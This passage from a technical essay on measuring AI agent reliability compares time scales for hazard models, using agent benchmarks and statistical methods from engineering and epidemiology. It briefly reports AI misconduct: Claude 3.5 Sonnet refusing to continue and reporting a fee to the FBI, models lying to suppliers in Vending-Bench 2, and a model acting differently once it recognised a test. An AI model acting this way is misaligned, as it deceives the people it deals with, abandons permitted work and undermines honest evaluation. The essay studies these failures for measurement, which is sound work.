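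### Length or number of items

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) separated these two possibilities in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*. They gave sixteen models easy tasks, such as counting the positive reviews in a set, using only items that all the models had judged correctly one at a time. Success rates declined slowly up to about 100 items, and at 2,000 items every model's success rate was below 20%.

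The researchers then added filler to the items, raising their average length from 136 tokens to 326. For a given number of items, success barely changed. Across all their tests, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with length. When they held the number of items fixed, the correlation with length almost disappeared.

Part of this result follows from how they define success. An exact count normally requires the model to judge every item correctly. With an independent error rate of 0.1% per item, the chance of getting all of them right is 82% for 200 items and 14% for 2,000. A constant hazard per item would therefore explain much of the decline even if length had no effect, so items handled are a better candidate for the time scale than tokens read. Zhao's arithmetic chains suggest that length does matter, since longer lists caused errors even in steps that did not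 use the extra entries. However, those entries were also items rather than filler.

All of these tests use single prompts. For agents, the best evidence comes from *ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which had nine coding agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, restore missing features in web applications. A task had one to eight missing features, each building on earlier ones. The average success rate fell from 83.4% with one feature to 23.1% with eight, while the median prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens.

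Prompt size does not explain most of that fall. Among runs whose prompts averaged 40,000–80,000 tokens, success still fell from 82.6% to 24.2%. Runs with larger prompts did worse on tasks with one missing feature (54.5% success for prompts of 120,000–200,000 tokens), but barely worse on tasks with eight. When Kim and colleagues compared runs of the same task, those with larger prompts succeeded slightly more often (a correlation of 0.11).

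These results don't prove that long prompts are harmless, because an agent that inspects the application more thoroughly fills more of its context, and what it learned may help it succeed. In Duchesne's terms, context fill is an internal measure. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a hazard proportional to the text read at each step, and Vending-Bench likewise found no clear link between breakdowns and full context windows.

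A scaffold can also keep context fill low even when the material is very long. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), a scaffold that divides documents among sub-agents kept Claude Sonnet 4.5's score above 76% on material of up to 4 million tokens, with no steady decline. Each length had only 14 to 16 questions, so the test could have missed a modest decline.

### Context fill and summaries in the hazard model

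The discrete-time hazard model from the previous section can include context fill if the analyst records it at every step. The fill at each step then replaces the run's fixed conditions in the model. If the analyst measures fill in units of 100,000 tokens, the odds of failure grow by a factor of *e*^*β* for each extra 100,000 tokens in the context.

Suppose that factor is 2, and that the hazard is 0.001 per step with an empty context. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens per step and keeps its full history has a 65% chance of surviving 200 steps. If the scaffold instead summarizes the history down to 20,000 tokens each time it reaches 100,000, it does so twice in those 200 steps, and the chance rises to 75%, assuming the summaries do no harm. If each summary adds more than about a 7% risk of failure, the agent is more likely to survive with its full history.

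In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly measured the harm from summarising the history of agents that operate simulated apps. They saved the apps' state at 590 points where the scaffold had summarised the history, and continued from each point both with the summary and with the recent history intact. With the summary, the agent's next action was blocked or returned an error 10.8 percentage points more often. The gap stayed positive over the next few actions, and agents given the summary also repeated more of their earlier work.

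A blocked action is often recoverable, so the 10.8 points can't be compared with the 7% in the example. But the risk jumps when context fill is at its lowest, so a model that includes only fill would get the timing wrong. Adding the number of steps since the last summary to the model would help.

The damage depends heavily on how the scaffold writes the summary. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, far tighter than in normal use, Min and colleagues found that MiniMax-M3 completed 62–77% of tasks, depending on the method, compared with 85.7% with its full history. Kimi-K2.7-Code completed 84.5% with the best summarising prompt, slightly more than the 82.7% with its full history, but less than 60% with every other method.

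*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) identifies one cause. Most of the 29 summarising prompts it examined ask for next steps, and the agent later can't tell a plan the summariser made up from an established fact. Pruning the summaries made repeated runs more consistent in all four settings tested.

Discarding history without a good summary can be worse than letting it grow. Mittal found that each doubling of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69 when models received a shortened history, and by 0.44 otherwise. Mittal concludes that step count, not context length, drives the decline, but shortening the history also removed information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

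A single missing item can be enough to cause an error. In a pilot run in *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026), an agent doing additions could see only its last four steps. Its first error came at step 7, the first step that needed a number from outside that window. In such cases, the hazard jumps when the agent needs the missing item, however full the context is.

An agent can lack information it needs even when its context window is nearly empty. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that diagnoses computer faults and never used more than 5.75% of its window in 720 runs. The agent's software cut some of the tool output before the model saw it. Accuracy closely followed where the cuts had removed data, though the researchers have not established that the cuts caused the errors.

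Lost memory also affects the step count. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed, leaving the agents with only a short fragment of their history. They repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. If the same share of runs had failed as before, the failure rate per turn would have dropped by about a quarter.

A reset can also help if it removes failed actions from the context. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, paused an agent partway through a simulated household task and inserted one to three turns that changed neither the simulation nor the number of actions the agent had left. Neutral turns lowered its success rate by 0.9–5.9 percentage points, and failed actions of the same length lowered it by a further 1.9–3.8 points. Deleting one failed action from the history raised the success rate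 by 2.0–2.5 points. The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model, so the effects may differ in size for stronger models. But a few turns take up little of a context window, and a hazard model based only on token count would not distinguish a failed action from a neutral turn of the same length.

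## Simulated days

Tests built around a simulated business often measure time in simulated days, because events in the business continue after the agent stops working. Rent still falls due, deliveries arrive and stock expires, but the step and token counts stop rising.

Simulated days make it possible to count failures of omission, which a count of consequential actions misses. In *AutoVend*, a 2026 test, one agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, and each machine on each day counts as one site-day. Machines were empty on 25.2% of site-days under Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 1.7% under DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The 1.7% equals three days out of 180, the time the first delivery takes. An empty machine leaves no entry in a log of the agent's actions, so a rate per day is the natural measure of this failure.

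### The clock in Vending-Bench

In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, Andon Labs, February 2025), the agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It has to find suppliers by email, order stock and set prices. Depending on the tool, a call takes 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours of simulated time, and one tool skips to the next day. The software calculates sales once a day and delivers suppliers' replies when a new day begins.

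A run stopped after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours of real time. Agents differed in how many simulated days they covered in 2,000 messages. OpenAI's o3-mini got furthest, reaching day 222 at about nine messages a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run used 1,076 messages in about 18 simulated days, or 60 a day.

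Only tool calls advance this clock, so its speed after a breakdown depends on what the agent does next. In that short run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet thought an order had arrived before it had, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. It then reported the $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. By message 391 it was refusing to continue, so the last two thirds of the messages probably covered very little simulated time. In its worst run, o3-mini typed its tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, which would also have stopped the clock.

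Other agents broke down by waiting. In some stretches o3-mini did nothing but skip to the next day, which advances simulated time as fast as possible. By contrast, simulated time barely advances for an agent that has stopped using its tools, although neither agent is running the business.

### Two measures, two rankings

Backlund and Petersson recorded when each agent stopped selling anything. They reported this both as a number of simulated days and as a share of all the simulated days in the run:

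| | Days until sales stopped | Rank | Share of the run | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 1 | 82.2% | 2 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 2 | 80.3% | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 3 | 73.2% | 4 |
| Human | 67 | 4 | 100.0% | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 5 | 50.3% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 6 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 7 | 43.8% | 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 8 | 15.8% | 9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | 42.4% | 8 |
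| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 10 | 12.9% | 10 |

When the ranking uses the share of the run spent selling instead of the number of days, the human moves from fourth place to first, and two pairs of models swap places. GPT-4o kept selling for 15 days longer than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its runs also lasted longer. Dividing the days of selling by their share of the run suggests an average run of about 129 days for GPT-4o and 90 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so GPT-4o also spent more days without selling.

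Neither of the human's ranks means much. One person did the task once, for five hours, and the run is censored because the session ended on day 67 while sales were continuing. The correct entry is "more than 67 days", which is compatible with any rank from first to fourth. The 100% is equally uninformative, because any run that ends while sales continue gets 100%.

The same problem may affect the models. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a working strategy throughout, so its sales may have stopped only because it ran out of messages. If the averages include such runs as failures at the message limit, they understate how long the better models would have lasted.

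Each model had only five runs, so chance could easily explain a gap as small as the one between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. An average can also hide large differences between runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average of 15 days doesn't represent any of its runs, because four failed within a few days without selling anything and the fifth did well.

The share of the run is also measured in simulated days rather than work done. If the simulated date did not advance during the last 1,300 of an agent's 2,000 messages, the agent could have sold something on every day of its run and still have spent 65% of its messages achieving nothing. Its sales would have stopped about a third of the way through the run when measured in messages.

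### How a message limit favours slow agents

Rankings by days and by share can disagree even if every agent has a constant hazard per step. Agents A and B from the first section have hazards of 0.001 and 0.0005 per step and take 20 and 60 steps per simulated day. Suppose one test stops both after 2,000 steps and another after 180 days, and that each agent keeps up its pace even after it has failed:

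| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Test of 2,000 steps** | | |
| Simulated days in the test | 100 | 33 |
| Average days until failure or the end | 43 | 21 |
| Average share of the run before failure | 43% | 63% |
| Chance of finishing without a failure | 13.5% | 36.8% |
| **Test of 180 days** | | |
| Steps in the test | 3,600 | 10,800 |
| Chance of finishing without a failure | 2.7% | 0.5% |

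In the 2,000-step test, A lasts twice as many days as B because it spreads its steps over more days, but B gets through more of its work before failing. Both agents have the same number of chances to go wrong in a fixed number of steps, but B has three times as many as A in a fixed number of days.

A message limit also distorts how agents appear to change over time. With 2,000 messages, a run can get past day 120 only if it averages fewer than 17 messages a day. Backlund and Petersson noticed that all the main models seemed to use their tools much less after about day 120. Part of that drop occurs because the busiest runs have already reached the limit. Backlund and Petersson attribute the decline for the two best models mostly to the falling number of runs still going. But o3-mini did slow down, with long idle periods that coincided with a fall in its net worth around day 150.

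On a scale of simulated days, a message limit removes busy agents first, so the hazard at late dates is estimated only from slow ones. Statisticians call this informative censoring. Standard survival methods assume that the runs that drop out would have faced the same risk as those that remain. On a scale of messages, the limit cuts off every run at the same point, so the problem disappears.

In the extreme case, an agent that only skips to the next day would last about 260 days, longer than any model in Vending-Bench. Its $500 would cover the $2 daily fee for 250 days, and the run would end after ten more unpaid days. This agent would be the most durable if failure means bankruptcy, but it would count as failing from the start if failure means making no sales.

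Survival in days also depends on the daily fee the designers set. When Backlund and Petersson raised it to $5, every run by GPT-4o mini ended before day 100. Removing the fee did not increase sales, because the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. A bankruptcy rate per simulated day is therefore meaningful only for a stated starting balance and daily fee.

### Whether breakdowns followed a full memory

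Backlund and Petersson also used simulated days to test whether agents broke down because their context had filled up. The scaffold gave each agent the last 30,000 tokens of its history. For each of the nine models, they compared the average day this window filled with the average day sales stopped. The correlation was 0.167, so they concluded that growing input could not be the only cause of the breakdowns.

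That statistic is weak evidence either way. It depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped on day 25 although its memory did not fill until day 111. Without that model the correlation rises to 0.81, but that doesn't show that full memories cause breakdowns, because both dates are measured in simulated days. An agent that does little per day takes longer both to fill its memory and to reach any given amount of work, so differences in pace alone would make the two dates correlate.

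The timing within each model is more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. GPT-4o mini also deteriorated when its memory held only 10,000 tokens. A fuller context may still raise the risk, as other experiments suggest, but reaching the memory limit does not by itself explain these breakdowns.

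### Tests with a fixed number of days

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to Vending-Bench, gives every agent up to one simulated year. A run ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row, so an agent that only waited would reach that limit by about day 261. A run has 3,000–6,000 messages, and the model writes 60–100 million tokens. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs took these complications from running real vending machines.

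Agents have improved considerably since 2025. Each model again starts with $500, and its score is its average bank balance at the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the original test, every model on average stopped selling before the end of its run. The best models now tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, and Andon Labs sees no sign that their performance deteriorates.

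The choice of time scale matters less when an agent uses tools at a steady rate, because the hazard then follows the same pattern over days as over steps. The daily hazard can still differ between equally reliable agents, since runs of 3,000 and 6,000 messages both cover one simulated year.

These scores are bank balances rather than failure times, so they do not give a hazard rate. The ranking of the models can also depend on when the test ends. In a chart from a conference organised by AI Engineer (2026), GPT-5.5 overtakes Claude Fable 5 only late in the simulated year, so a shorter test would have reversed their ranking. A profitable year also does not mean that the agent ran the business well. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times the best model's balance.

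*AutoVend* also fixes the span, but tool calls take no simulated time and each day ends when the agent closes it, so the amount of work in a day varies even more. Over three runs each, Kimi K3 averaged 517 tool calls in 180 days, or about 3 a day, and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 3,950, or about 22 a day. If both had the same hazard per call, GPT-6.1 Sol's hazard per day would be nearly eight times Kimi K3's. Call counts are only a rough measure of activity here, because an agent can restock up to 100 items in a single call.

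Doing little per day is not always a sign of failure. These are the average results, with a simple rule-based program for comparison:

| | Tool calls per simulated day | Final net assets (thousand yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.9 | 309 |
| Rule-based program | 9.0 | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.7 | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.8 | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.6 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.9 | 92 |

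GPT-6.1 Sol made the most calls and ended with the most money, but GLM-5.3-Flash beat DeepSeek with less than a third as many calls. So a tester can't tell from an agent's pace alone whether it is efficient or idle.

No agent can go bankrupt in AutoVend, because the run continues even if the agent's cash is negative. An agent that did nothing would pay a fixed fee of 80 yuan a day and survive the whole test, with 25,600 of its original 40,000 yuan left on day 180. To calculate a hazard rate, an analyst has to define some other failure. Falling below the starting capital doesn't work, because every agent does that on the first morning, when the simulator charges the fee before the agent can act.

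One could instead count a run as a failure if it ended with less money than it started with, but none of the 15 runs did. Even if the runs were independent and equally risky, zero failures in 15 would be compatible with a failure probability of up to 18% per run, at 95% confidence. The runs came from five different models in the same simulated world, so they provide even less evidence about any one agent.

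However, daily growth in assets fell between days 16–45 and days 136–165 in 13 of the 15 runs, and on average for all five models. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, even though some of those products had stopped selling. The weather, the holidays and the stock on hand also changed between the two periods, so *AutoVend* does not attribute the decline to the agents alone. DeepSeek's gross profit rose, but extra spending on storage and site visits cancelled out most of the gain.

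*MerchantBench* (2026), a simulation of an online store, found a clearer form of decline over 48 year-long runs. It warns that "long-running does not necessarily mean long-horizon", since some agents gradually stop acting and can reach day 365 without having managed the store for the full year. The best combination of model and scaffold ended with 27.3% of the average net assets of human participants.

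### What a simulated day leaves out

The amount an agent does in a simulated day varies between benchmarks. In *YC-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a startup for a simulated year in hundreds of turns, while Vending-Bench 2 takes thousands of messages to cover the same span. A turn may include several messages, but the difference is large enough that a hazard of 0.1% per day may not mean the same thing in both tests. Cost also varies by model. Andon Labs paid $104 in fees to run GPT-6 Sol for a simulated year and $810 to run GPT-6 Astra.

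The time the agent spends thinking doesn't affect the simulated calendar, and most events outside the agent happen only if the designers have programmed them. The simulation does fetch information about suppliers from the live web, but a run that covers months of business finishes within hours, so the web hardly changes during it.

Agents may also behave differently because they recognise the simulation. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in Vending-Bench 2 and knew it was being tested. It remembered from the original paper how the software calculates demand. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it treated customer complaints as exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it did not get wholesale prices. The report does not establish that suspicion caused the small orders, but a failure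 rate from such a run may not apply to a real shop.

For some failures, the number of simulated days is a poor measure of how many chances an agent had to fail. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. On day 6 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was already paying certain low prices, although its current supplier had refused its request for them. If failure means deceiving a supplier, the risk arises mainly when the agent negotiates. An agent that negotiates every day has far more chances to lie than one that reorders from the same supplier once a month, so a rate per negotiation would allow a fairer comparison than a rate per simulated day.

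## Testing which time scale makes agents comparable

Counting an agent's lies to suppliers per negotiation seems fairer than counting them per simulated day, but that depends on a guess about how the lies arise. Agent logs can be used to test such guesses, because busy and quiet runs tend to fail at the same ages when age is measured on an ideal time scale.

### A test for agent logs

The logs need to record steps, tool calls, tokens written, tokens processed, simulated time and real time at every event. Totals for the whole run are enough only if the pace is steady, because the test compares a failing run with the other runs at the same age.

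Suppose the same agent fails in four runs of the same job, two at a fast pace and two at a slow one:

| Steps per hour | Steps at failure | Hours at failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 600 | 10 |
| 60 | 720 | 12 |
| 20 | 640 | 32 |
| 20 | 680 | 34 |

At each failure, the analyst takes the failing run's pace and subtracts the average pace of all runs that reached that age. When age is measured in hours, both fast runs fail first. The differences are 60 − 40 = 20, then 60 − 33.3 = 26.7, then zero twice, for a total of 46.7. When age is measured in steps, the runs fail in the order fast, slow, slow, fast, and the differences total −13.3. This is much closer to zero, so steps look like the better scale for this agent.

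Four runs are too few to support a conclusion, and a real analysis would compare the sum with its standard error. Statistical software does this when fitting a Cox model, a regression in which each characteristic multiplies the hazard by a fixed factor at every age. Censored runs count towards the average until the age at which observation ended. The analyst can repeat the test with tokens per step in place of pace to see whether verbose runs fail earlier or later than terse ones.

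The test works only when the agents differ in ways that should not affect reliability. A scaffold that checks every payment twice should have a lower hazard at equal age, and a time scale that hid this would be useless. It is therefore better to look for an effect of pace within one agent. Comparing scaffolds tests the time scale only if they differ just in bookkeeping, for example if one logs a batch of twelve file reads as one step and the other logs it as twelve. If the hazard per step then differs, the difference comes from how steps are counted.

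Two agents may also need different scales. Suppose agent E has a hazard of 0.001 per step plus 0.01 per hour, and agent F has 0.002 per step plus 0.001 per hour. At 5 steps an hour, E's total hazard is 0.015 per hour and F's is 0.011, so F is safer. At 20 steps an hour, E's is 0.030 and F's is 0.041, so E is safer. No single scale is ideal for both agents, so a comparison has to give both coefficients for each agent or state the number of steps per hour.

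### Fitting a combined scale

If no single clock passes the test, a weighted sum might, such as

*φ* = hours + *w* × steps.

Kordonsky and Gertsbakh's method is to compute every run's age at failure under different values of *w*, then keep the *w* that gives those ages the smallest coefficient of variation (their standard deviation divided by their mean).

Duchesne applies the method to 30 steel specimens. Engineers loaded them with alternating blocks of low-stress and high-stress cycles until they broke, using six different mixtures on five specimens each. The smallest coefficient of variation comes from counting each high-stress cycle as 6.77 low-stress ones. These are the averages for each group, calculated from the raw data:

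| Share of high-stress cycles in the programme | Low-stress cycles at failure | High-stress cycles at failure | All cycles | Age on the fitted scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 316,000 | 16,000 | 333,000 | 427,000 |
| 20% | 150,000 | 37,000 | 187,000 | 402,000 |
| 40% | 76,000 | 49,000 | 125,000 | 409,000 |
| 60% | 44,000 | 64,000 | 107,000 | 475,000 |
| 80% | 14,000 | 52,000 | 66,000 | 366,000 |
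| 95% | 3,000 | 62,000 | 65,000 | 423,000 |

Steel seems to last five times as long under the gentlest programme as under the harshest when lifetime is measured in total cycles. On the fitted scale, the average lifetimes differ by at most 30% and show no trend. The coefficient of variation over all 30 specimens falls from about 66% to about 20%.

A multiplicative scale fitted to the same data did worse. When Duchesne plotted failure ages on this scale against the share of high-stress cycles, he found a hump, with the evenly mixed programmes appearing to last longest. The ages still followed a Weibull curve as well as those on the linear scale did, so a good fit to a survival curve is not evidence that the time scale is right.

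A precisely estimated weight does not guarantee comparable ages at failure either. In a similar experiment, 49 aluminium specimens went through seven loading programmes, and one cycle at high amplitude was estimated to count as 11.5 at low amplitude. On that scale, the ages at failure still differed between the programmes (*p* = 0.013). Duchesne suspects that the two cycle counts left out something about the loads that affected failure. A count of an agent's tool calls could fail in the same way, because reading a file and deleting one each add one to the count.

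Choosing the time scale with the smallest coefficient of variation works poorly when many runs are censored. Suppose an agent's hazard is low and depends only on hours. Half its runs take 10 steps an hour and half take 20, and the tester stops every run at 500 steps. An analyst who looks only at the runs that failed will find the failures spread evenly between 0 and 500 steps, with a coefficient of variation of 58%, compared with 66% in hours. The method therefore selects steps because the tester set the limit in steps, even though the risk doesn't depend on them.

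Duchesne proposes fixing this by estimating the whole survival curve with the censored runs included, and assuming a constant hazard beyond the last failure. But if most runs survive the test, as they do for good agents, the estimated mean and spread come mostly from that assumption.

### Ranks, likelihood and prediction

Rank-based estimation uses the test on the four runs to choose *w*. The analyst computes the sum of differences for many values of *w* and keeps the value that brings the sum closest to zero. Duchesne replaces the raw pace *r* with *r*/(1 + *w*·*r*), because this is the relative rate at which the run's age grows as *w* increases. Only the order of the ages matters, so the analyst does not have to assume a survival curve.

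For the steel specimens, the rank-based weight is 6.59, with a 95% interval from 5.4 to 10.1, close to the 6.77 from the other method. Rank-based estimation also handles censored runs, but censoring makes the estimates less precise. In Duchesne's simulations with samples of 102 and a true weight of 0.5, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.032 without censoring, 0.043 with 20% of items censored and 0.10 with 60%. For a more complicated scale, 60% censoring also raised the average estimate to 0.59. The marshmallow runs were even more heavily censored, at over 80%.

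Fitting *w* this way removes the overall trend with pace even if the scale is wrong, so passing the same test afterwards is little evidence that the scale is right. The analyst needs to look for a curved pattern, like the hump in the steel data, or test something not used in the fit, such as verbosity.

Likelihood requires a stronger assumption, namely the shape of the survival curve. The simplest case is a constant hazard of *a* per hour plus *b* per step. The log-likelihood is then

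Σ ln(*a* + *b*·*r*ᵢ) − *a* × (total hours) − *b* × (total steps),

where the sum runs over the failures and *r*ᵢ is the pace at the moment of failure *i*. The totals include the censored runs. The best estimates of *a* and *b* are the values that make this expression largest.

Suppose a tester runs the same agent at two paces:

| Steps per hour | Total hours | Total steps | Failures | Failures per hour |
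|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 30 | 0.015 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 45 | 0.045 |

The two rates give *a* + 10*b* = 0.015 and *a* + 40*b* = 0.045, so *b* is 0.001 per step and *a* is 0.005 per hour. An hour of waiting adds as much risk as five steps. Even with 75 failures, the 95% intervals are wide, from about 0.0005 to 0.0015 for *b* and from zero to about 0.013 for *a*. The data therefore rule out a risk that depends only on hours but are consistent with one that depends only on steps.

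Likelihood has the advantage of working even when nobody saw the exact moment of failure. Duchesne reanalysed inspections of 16 aircraft for cracks where the wing meets the fuselage. Each crack could have appeared at any time before the inspection that found it. Engineers wanted to know whether engine vibration or the shock of landing caused the cracks. The likelihood favoured flight hours over landings as the time scale, which suggests engine vibration. An agent whose work is correct at one checkpoint and wrong at the next gives the same kind of data.

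Likelihood is misleading if the assumed curve is wrong, because the fitted weight may shift to compensate. It also depends on the unit of time. The likelihood of a failure is a density, and a density per thousand steps is a thousand times the density per step. Analysts who fit one model in steps and another in hours therefore have to convert both to the same unit before comparing their likelihoods.

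The most convincing check is to predict failures in runs that were not used in the fit and that ran at a different pace. Fitted to the slow test alone, a hazard per step predicts 60 failures in the fast test, and a hazard per hour predicts 15. There were 45, so neither time scale is right by itself. The fitted sum of the two hazards reproduces both tests exactly, but only because it has two coefficients to match two rates. Checking it requires a third test, for example at 20 steps an hour, where it predicts 0.025 failures per hour.

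Holding out runs at random is much less useful, because the held-out runs then have the same mix of paces as the rest, and almost any scale predicts them well. In one of Duchesne's simulated samples, the estimated weight was about 30 million when the true weight was 840, yet the fitted model gave one survival probability as 56% when the true value was 55%.

### When two clocks advance together

Duchesne also analyses the failures of 40 locomotive traction motors, with the days and miles that each had run. The motors ran such similar distances per day that a straight line through the origin accounts for 97.6% of the variation in mileage. Rank-based estimation put all the weight on miles when the scale was linear and all of it on days when the scale was multiplicative. In both cases the 95% interval covered practically every possible weight, so neither estimate is informative. Lawless, Hu and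 Cao could separate age from mileage for car parts because car owners drive very different distances.

Agent tests can have the same problem as the traction motors, since a test usually runs one scaffold at full speed on the same servers. If the tester above had run only the slow test, the 0.015 failures per hour could have come entirely from elapsed time or entirely from steps, at 0.0015 failures per step. Both explanations fit the slow test equally well, but at 40 steps an hour the first predicts 0.015 failures per hour and the second predicts 0.06. More runs at the slow pace would measure the 0.015 more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

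The remedy is to vary usage on purpose. The tester can give the agent the same jobs with and without pauses between steps, at low and high reasoning effort, and with a small and a large context limit. Pauses change the real time per step, reasoning effort changes the tokens written per step, and the context limit changes the tokens processed per step. To measure the effect of each, the tester can run all eight combinations and assign jobs to them at random.

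Some of these changes affect more than the time scale being tested. A pause leaves the model's input unchanged, unless the scaffold shows the model the time. More reasoning effort adds tokens but may also improve the agent's performance, and a smaller context limit may remove information the agent needs. If failures halve when the agent reasons for longer, that isn't evidence against using tokens as the time scale, because the tester has in effect changed the agent. Blank filler text is a better way to add only tokens, though Du and colleagues found that even blanks can lower accuracy.

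The analyst should compare runs by the pace the tester assigned, because the pace an agent achieves also depends on whether the agent is in trouble.

The range of paces matters more than the number of runs. Duchesne concludes that 100 items are far too few to estimate a linear scale when usage hardly varies, but 30 can be enough when it varies widely. When usage varied little, the estimated weight was often at the extreme end of its range, and one version of the 95% interval contained the true weight only 48% of the time.

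### Keeping two clocks in the model

Instead of combining two clocks, an analyst can let the hazard depend on both. With only one clock, the result can depend on which is chosen, as a German hospital study shows. In *The choice of time scales in survival analysis has implications*, Vilsmeier, Büchele and colleagues (2026) compared 29,607 elderly patients with fractures who were admitted before or after their hospital was certified to treat such cases. With calendar date as the time scale, certification appeared to raise the hazard of death by 13% (95% interval 4% to 23%). With time since admission, the estimated increase was 4% and not statistically significant.

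The hazard of death is highest just after admission and then falls. Patients from before certification entered earlier, so on any given date they had usually been through more of the dangerous period than the patients they were compared with. The difference disappeared when Vilsmeier and colleagues put both time scales in the model (a hazard ratio of 1.00) and when they matched patients by admission date.

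An operator who upgrades a scaffold could make the same mistake. Suppose runs have a 2% risk of failure on their first day and 0.5% on each later day. Just after the upgrade, all the runs on the new version are in their first day, while most runs on the old version are past it. A chart of failure rates by date would show the new version failing up to four times as often, even if the upgrade had changed nothing.

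Epidemiologists have argued for decades about whether to measure time from birth or from the day a person joined a study. The choice can change the sign of an estimate. *Time Scales in Epidemiological Analysis* describes an analysis of women with early breast cancer in which a younger age at diagnosis was associated with lower mortality on one scale and higher mortality on the other.

Often, though, the choice of time scale makes little difference. *Time Scales in Epidemiological Analysis* estimated the effect of blood pressure on deaths from heart disease in 54 groups, with 236,624 people in all. When both analyses adjusted for the age at which people joined, the estimates on the two scales differed significantly in only 3 groups. When the analysis by age didn't make this adjustment, they differed significantly in 40.

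There is a simple case in which the two scales must agree. If the hazard grows exponentially with age, as *c*·e^(*ψ*·age), and a person joined at age *a*₀ and has been in the study for time *t*, then the hazard is

*c* · e^(*ψ*·*a*₀) · e^(*ψ*·*t*).

Age at joining only multiplies the hazard by a constant, so a Cox model that measures time from the day of joining can include it as an ordinary covariate. Ignoring it is still a mistake, because 14 of the 18 groups whose hazard looked exponential gave significantly different results when the analysis by age left out age at joining.

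When logging starts partway through an agent's run, the run should enter the comparison only at the age it had reached when logging began. Suppose every run is already 1,000 steps old at that point, and observation lasts another 1,000 steps. An analyst who counts all 2,000 steps as observed will roughly halve the estimated hazard, because no run that failed in the first 1,000 steps could have entered the data.

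Angela Carollo's dissertation, *Statistical analysis of time-to-event data with multiple time scales*, models the hazard as a surface over two time scales, and *TwoTimeScales* (Carollo, Eilers and colleagues, 2026) provides software to fit one. The software divides the two scales into a grid, counts the failures and the time at risk in each cell, and fits a smooth surface by penalizing abrupt changes between neighbouring cells. In an example with 2,982 breast cancer patients, the time scales are the patient's age and the time since surgery. The 1,229 deaths supported a surface about as complex as a model with 12 free parameters, but few agent tests record close to that many failures.

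The software assumes that both clocks run at the same speed and differ only in where they start. It therefore can't combine steps with hours, but it can combine steps since the start of the run with steps since the context was last summarized. If summaries cause failures, the hazard surface should be high just after a summary, however long the run has lasted. Carollo and colleagues warn against interpreting the surface where there were no data, such as long stretches without a summary late in a run.

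Some time scales are not defined for every agent. *Modelling multiple time-scales with flexible parametric survival models* compares 9,164 Swedish patients with a blood disease to 35,763 people from the general population, for whom time since diagnosis has no meaning. Similarly, the number of steps since the last summary has no meaning for an agent that keeps its full history, so comparing it with an agent that summarizes its history requires a time scale that both share.

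Multi-state models give each stage of a process its own clock. In *Multi-state Models For Disease Histories Based On Longitudinal Data*, Wiegrebe, Piller and colleagues (2025) followed 142,667 people from health through mild to severe kidney disease. The risk of getting worse was highest for those whose disease began early, and it rose further with age. An agent could also pass from sound to faulty to visibly failed. The natural clock would count steps from the start of the run until the first fault, then steps from that fault until the visible failure.

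The extra time scales bring back the problem of the traction motors. Age equals age at onset plus time since onset, so among people who are already ill, no analysis can separate the linear effects of all three. In simulations, Wiegrebe and colleagues found that a model with several time scales was less robust than one with a single scale and a separate hazard for each stage. A typical agent test produces few failures, so the simpler model is the better place to start.

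### Failures per order

For many comparisons, the analyst can count failures per unit of work, like Musa's natural units, instead of per step or token. If the work is processing orders, each order counts once, however many steps a scaffold logs for it, and the customer cares about failures per order.

The time scale should count orders due, not orders filled. An agent that stops working fills no more orders, so a scale of orders filled would record no more time for it just as it starts failing its customers. The agent could also improve its rate by skipping difficult orders. Customers or the tester determine how many orders are due, so the agent can't slow the clock, and an order that never ships counts as a failure.

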